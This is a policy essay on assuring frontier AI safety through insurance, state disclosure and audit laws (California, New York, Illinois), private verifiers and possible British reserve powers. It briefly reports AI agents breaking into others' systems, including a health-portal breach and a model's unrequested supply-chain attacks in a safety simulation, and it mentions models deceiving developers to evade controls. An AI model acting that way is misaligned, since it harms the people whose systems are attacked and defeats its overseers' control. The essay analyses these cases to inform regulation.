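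An industry's shared reputation is an even weaker safeguard. Nash finds that trade associations' environmental codes appear in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. Such an industry has an incentive to improve its image, which it can do by becoming safer or by advertising. King and Lenox make a similar point by comparing chemical companies with fishermen. A village that overfishes will soon have no fish, whereas a chemical company suffers from its pollution mainly if people find out.

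An insurer has a stronger interest in the facts because it pays when something goes wrong. If an insurer in the worked example charged a careless firm at least 26 more than a careful one, both firms would be careful even without a fine. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains how this has worked for building codes. Insurers base their prices partly on how strictly each town enforces its code, which gives local governments a reason to adopt good codes.

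But as that title indicates, insurers have been backing away from AI. They normally set prices using records of past losses, and there are very few records of serious harm from frontier models. An insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one will charge both the same, which removes the incentive to be careful. Developers can also decline to buy insurance unless the law or their customers require it.

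Legal liability gives companies a reason to buy insurance, but damages beyond what would bankrupt a company don't deter it any further. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents, deals with part of this problem. The blogger Reddy, who proposes applying its approach to AI, explains that each operator must buy as much private insurance as it can get. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators have to contribute, so each has a financial reason to care how its competitors run their plants.

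A scheme like the Price-Anderson Act, which makes nuclear operators share the costs of one another's accidents, could suit frontier AI. The developers are few and mostly rich, they understand one another's technology better than any official does, and they would have a reason to report a reckless competitor. But the scheme might also encourage the large companies to keep out newcomers by calling them unsafe. The Act also limits how much operators must pay in total, so they have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that limit. Nuclear operators accepted the shared costs because the law wouldn't let them run a reactor otherwise, and frontier developers are unlikely to volunteer for the same arrangement.

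## Can a light law still give real assurance?

Frontier developers won't voluntarily do everything that assurance requires, so a government that wants assurance has to compel some of it by law. Three American states have fairly light laws. California and New York require frontier developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, and Illinois will also require an outside audit. None of the three laws lets an official hold back a dangerous model. British proposals would add that power, which makes them harder to call light.

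### Publish a policy and keep to it

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every developer of such a model to publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, and to report the most serious incidents. A large developer, one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

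The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses and how it protects unreleased model weights. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. On internal use, California requires more than the EU's AI Act, which may not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own use.

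SB 53 makes a voluntary commitment enforceable, because the attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about it. But the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking the law.

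New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same thresholds but requires companies to describe their safety measures "in detail", and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After the technology industry lobbied against the bill, legislators agreed with Hochul to drop the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The ban's wording was vague, but it was the closest New York came to a stated standard.

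| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
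| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

### Which incidents count?

The reporting deadlines matter less than the definition of a critical safety incident, which is narrow and almost identical in the three states. Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights count only if they lead to death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could steal a frontier model without triggering a report. The other two categories are harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage) and a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

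No injuries have been reported from OpenAI's breach of the Australian health portal in June 2026. If the same thing had happened to a Californian agency, SB 53 probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report it unless its agent had also deceived the company, and the law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A 72-hour reporting deadline is no better than a 15-day one for an incident that neither law covers. Near misses are often the most useful warnings, and legislators could require companies to report them without extending the law to more companies.

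Only California's law has been in force long enough to produce a record of compliance, and much of that record is confidential. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. The summary may show how many incidents developers have reported, but not how many they have missed or chosen not to disclose.

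The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that must have a framework. Fines for repeated violations could add up, but if a court counted all 80 incidents in the California attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI as separate violations of SB 53, it could impose at most $80 million.

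All three laws also share the weakness of any threshold based on training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training in one design may need only 10^24 in another that lets the model try many answers or reason for longer. The second model would fall outside all three laws despite having the same capability. The leading developers will probably cross the threshold anyway, so the gap matters most for newcomers. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

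### Can a company comply with a weak policy?

Critics object that a disclosure law without a standard lets a company publish a weak policy and comply with it. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that helps novices make a pathogen, while another promises only to consider that danger when deciding whether to release a model. Both have described their approach, as SB 53 requires. If both then release such a model, only the first has violated its framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to promise as little as possible.

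Supporters of disclosure have two good replies. Nobody yet knows the right limits for many of these risks, so it helps if several companies publish theirs and outsiders can compare them. The framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, so a company that ignores a good standard would have to do so fairly openly.

These replies show that disclosure is useful, but not that it gives assurance. A company can describe how it approaches a standard without adopting that standard, and New York's requirement for detail makes a policy clearer but not stricter. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, also let each member set its own targets, and members improved no faster than other companies.

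A legislature could fix this without heavy regulation by letting an expert agency set a minimum standard for each framework, such as the highest acceptable result on a particular test, and revise it every year. This would affect only companies that already have to write a framework.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois had enacted SB 315 by July 2026. The law uses the same core template as the other two laws, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. SB 315's main addition is a compulsory audit. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the audit requirement as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

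The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety, and may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published. The company can make auditors read sensitive material on its premises and restrict their notes.

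The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Much of this resembles the outside audit in the White House Accord, except that a company can be fined for skipping the Illinois audit.

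Illinois was sensible to audit a company's controls rather than a single model. A test of one version soon becomes outdated, but a finding that nobody reads a monitoring system's alerts will probably remain useful until the company fixes the problem.

The Illinois law still provides only part of what assurance requires. Auditors will measure each company mainly against its own framework, so a weak framework is easy to satisfy, and they don't have to test the model themselves. The Act entitles the state only to a copy of the report that the company has redacted, although Cooley writes that the company must give the state the report. The company may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cyber security, public safety or national security, which could include the passages officials most need to read.

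A bad audit report has no automatic consequence. The attorney general could use it to seek a fine if the company has broken its framework, but he can't stop the company from releasing its next model. Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to consider legal privilege, which protects some communications with lawyers. For the public, though, helping regulators is a large part of an audit's purpose.

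### Dean Ball's private inspectors

Dean Ball, who helped draft the White House's AI Action Plan, wants private organisations to do much of the checking. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, written after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, he accepts that America succeeded with computers and the internet by regulating them lightly. But he thinks AI is different enough that leaving it alone is unlikely to work.

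He also rejects licensing, because he can't imagine one body handling risks as varied as those of a general-purpose technology. He worries that the industry or its opponents would put political pressure on such a body, and that it would hold too much power over a technology that affects everything.

Ball's alternative has three parts. The federal government would make the transparency rules of California and New York a national standard, and it would fund specialised testing for national-security risks. A network of private organisations would inspect the biggest developers to check whether their claims about safeguards are true, and could also answer specific questions from federal officials. Ball names METR and Apollo Research as early examples of such organisations.

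This proposal would provide an independent check and, if the inspectors had a right of entry, access to information. It has an advantage over a government agency because private inspectors can pay well, specialise and compete. It may also suit a public that trusts neither the government nor AI companies. According to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, about two in three Americans have little or no faith in Washington's ability to regulate AI well, and nearly six in ten doubt that companies will develop and use it responsibly.

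But, like the auditors under the White House Accord, the inspectors would have no agreed risk limit to apply. If they confirmed that a company's safeguards stop 90% of attempts to misuse a model, someone would still have to decide whether 90% is enough. Ball also leaves open who would choose and pay the inspectors.

### Who picks the verifier?

California has begun to build a system of private verification with two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

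GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require developers to hire a verifier. A developer that does may choose its verifier and pay it market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Illinois has a similar rule for its mandatory audits, and also forbids the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other.

These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts, such as a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor expects to earn $40 million from a developer over the coming years, and that a harsh report would raise the chance of losing this work by 25 percentage points. A harsh report then costs the auditor $10 million on average. If an auditor caught being lenient would lose the state's approval, and with it $60 million of business, leniency pays only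 if the chance of being caught is below one in six. If losing approval would cost only $5 million, leniency pays even when the auditor is sure to be caught.

SB 813 may be closer to the second case. The agency must write procedures for suspending a verifier over conflicts of interest, poor standards or misleading reports, which is a good start. But a verifier that loses its designation could still keep its clients, because developers don't have to use a designated verifier and Illinois doesn't require its auditors to have California's designation.

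Legislators nearly made shopping for a lenient verifier much more attractive. In April 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described a version that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if an approved private body had certified it. One version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) was milder. It presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could try to rebut that presumption. Under either version, a certificate from the most lenient approved body would have protected a developer as much as one from the strictest.

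Under the final law, an audit that meets the state's standards is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This is a much better incentive because a court can ask how thorough the audit was, which gives a developer that expects to be sued some reason to pay for a good one.

A state could reduce the problem further by assigning auditors from its registry and paying them from a levy on developers. Illinois will already charge large developers for the cost of administering its Act, so a levy for audits would be a fairly small addition. But few organisations can do this work, and if the state assigned a weak auditor, the developer would lose time and the public would learn little. Letting developers choose from a short list, and requiring them to change auditors every few years, might be a reasonable compromise.

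### A British law in reserve

Britain could pass a law now but hold its strongest powers in reserve until, for example, a model reaches a stated capability or a serious incident occurs. This appeals to people who expect AI to become dangerous but doubt that it is dangerous enough yet.

The Tony Blair Institute's 2024 paper came fairly close to this idea. It recommended a narrow law on frontier safety, phased in, with experts setting thresholds and rules on access to models outside the main statute. It noted a debate about whether to create a frontier regulator soon or wait for a later bill, possibly giving ministers interim powers. At the time, the institute thought existing systems posed too little risk to justify restrictive rules. AI agents have since broken into other people's systems, so some of the conditions for stricter rules may already be met.

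A reserve power needs a trigger stated in advance, and that trigger can also serve as the missing standard. For example, ministers might set a limit of 10% on how often a model may carry out an unrequested supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation. The pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra would have exceeded that limit, since it carried out such attacks in 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's filters switched off. If AISI had finished the test in time, everyone would have known this before the release.

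But officials can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold unless they can examine it. If the right of access, like the other powers, took effect only once a model had crossed the threshold, companies could keep the powers from being triggered by declining tests. The right of access therefore has to apply from the first day, and only the power to stop a release can wait. An incident is easier to notice than a crossed threshold, but waiting for one would be too late to prevent irreversible harm.

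The prospect of rules also creates uncertainty for companies. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a speaker complained that companies had to prepare for potentially heavy-handed measures while the government left them "in a state of flux" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A badly defined reserve power would add to this uncertainty, but a precise one might reduce it, since a company could test its own model against the published trigger and know whether it was covered. In a June debate, also on Parallel Parliament, another speaker denied that it was too soon to legislate and called for "right-sized" rules.

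### Should AISI hold the powers?

People who want to put AISI on a statutory footing may mean different things. A statute could give the institute independence from ministers, a right to examine models, a power to stop releases, or some combination.

The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to be independent but have no regulatory powers. It warned that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier British body, was less effective because it never gained the independence it was supposed to have. It preferred the model of the National Data Guardian, who is legally independent of the health department and issues only guidance, while a separate regulator enforces the rules. The Institute thought AISI would lose its position as a trusted technical body if it became a regulator.

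Letting AISI stop a release would make developers' engineers less frank with its testers, which is a good objection to that power. The objection is weaker against a legal right of access, because AISI could keep working by agreement and use the right only when a company refused. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a separate regulator with AISI as its adviser, which would let the testers stay on reasonably friendly terms with developers.

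The separation between AISI and the regulator can't be complete. A developer would know that whatever it told AISI might reach the regulator, so it might share less than it does now. A British right of access would also fail if the US government used export controls to forbid a company to comply. The law would therefore probably make access to reluctant companies more reliable but willing companies a little less candid, which would be a good trade if the reluctant companies are the more dangerous ones.

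### Does a power to stop become a licence?

Opponents of these proposals argue that any power to stop a release tends to become a licence. This argument has some force. Officials can make little use of such a power if they learn about a model on the day it launches, especially if the developer is publishing the weights, so they need notice and enough time to run tests. A developer that must give notice and wait a month to see whether anyone objects is in much the same position as one that needs permission. Even if the law required no wait, a sensible company would ask for informal approval before spending heavily on a launch.

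Some supporters of stronger rules openly want to go further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a path from light duties to heavier ones. A requirement to give notice of a large training run would become a requirement to assess its risks and eventually to get approval in advance. A duty to share test results would lead to independent testing and then to a "release gate", where regulators decide whether a high-risk model may go on sale. Belfield thinks the burden would be modest because only a few companies carry out such training runs, once or twice a year.

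The Illinois law contains a possible first step. From January 2027, large developers must file a statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. For now, this is only registration. The statement covers details such as the company's owners and contact information, the Act gives officials no grounds to refuse it on safety, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. But a later legislature could add safety conditions to the filing requirement.

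Laws can also get lighter, as New York's did before it took effect. Legislators there started with a ban on releasing dangerous models and ended with disclosure requirements. Each step that Belfield describes on the path to a licence would need a new decision.

It also matters what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under American merger law, companies must tell the government about large mergers and usually wait 30 days, but the deal can go ahead if officials don't act, and they normally need a court to block it. The government can therefore stop a merger without requiring every merger to get its permission. A British law could similarly make the regulator publish its reasons for ordering a company to hold back a model, have the order expire after a few weeks and allow a quick appeal, so that a slow or timid regulator couldn't delay a release indefinitely.

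A month's delay would still be a real constraint on developers, even if the law doesn't call it a licence. The delay seems reasonable for a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, but it would be excessive for a chatbot that recommends recipes. Whether such a law stays light therefore depends mostly on how it defines a covered model.

### Light for whom?

The table compares the designs by what each would require of frontier developers. The last row assumes a British law with a published trigger, access for AISI from the start and a separate regulator that can stop a release.

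| Design | Stated standard | Access to information | Independent check | Power to act on a bad result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California and New York laws | No: each company writes its own | Partial: summaries and some incidents | No | Weak: small fines |
| Illinois law | No: each company writes its own | Good for auditors, partial for the state | Partial: yearly audit by a firm the company chooses | Weak: small fines |
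| California's voluntary verifiers | Partial: standards for verifiers | Only what the company agrees to | Partial: only if the company wants it | No |
| Ball's proposal | No common limit on risk | Depends on whether the inspectors have a right of entry | Yes, if they are truly independent | None specified |
| British law with reserve powers | Yes, for the risks the trigger covers | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the trigger is met |

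Every design here is light for most businesses. None of them puts new duties on a shop or hospital that uses AI, or on a start-up that builds on someone else's model. Under California's law, a company that trains its own frontier model has only basic publishing and reporting duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

The disclosure laws are also light for the handful of large developers, which published frameworks and reports on their models before any law required it. OpenAI has endorsed the approach as the basis of a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A company may support a law because it is sound, or because it costs little and might prevent a stricter one. Illinois requires more, but a yearly audit is a small burden for a company with revenue above $500 million.

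A power to stop a release is a light burden only for companies that never come close to triggering it. A developer that does could lose months of sales, and its investors would be right to call the law burdensome. A government that adopts this design can honestly promise a light touch to nearly every business in the country, but not to frontier developers.
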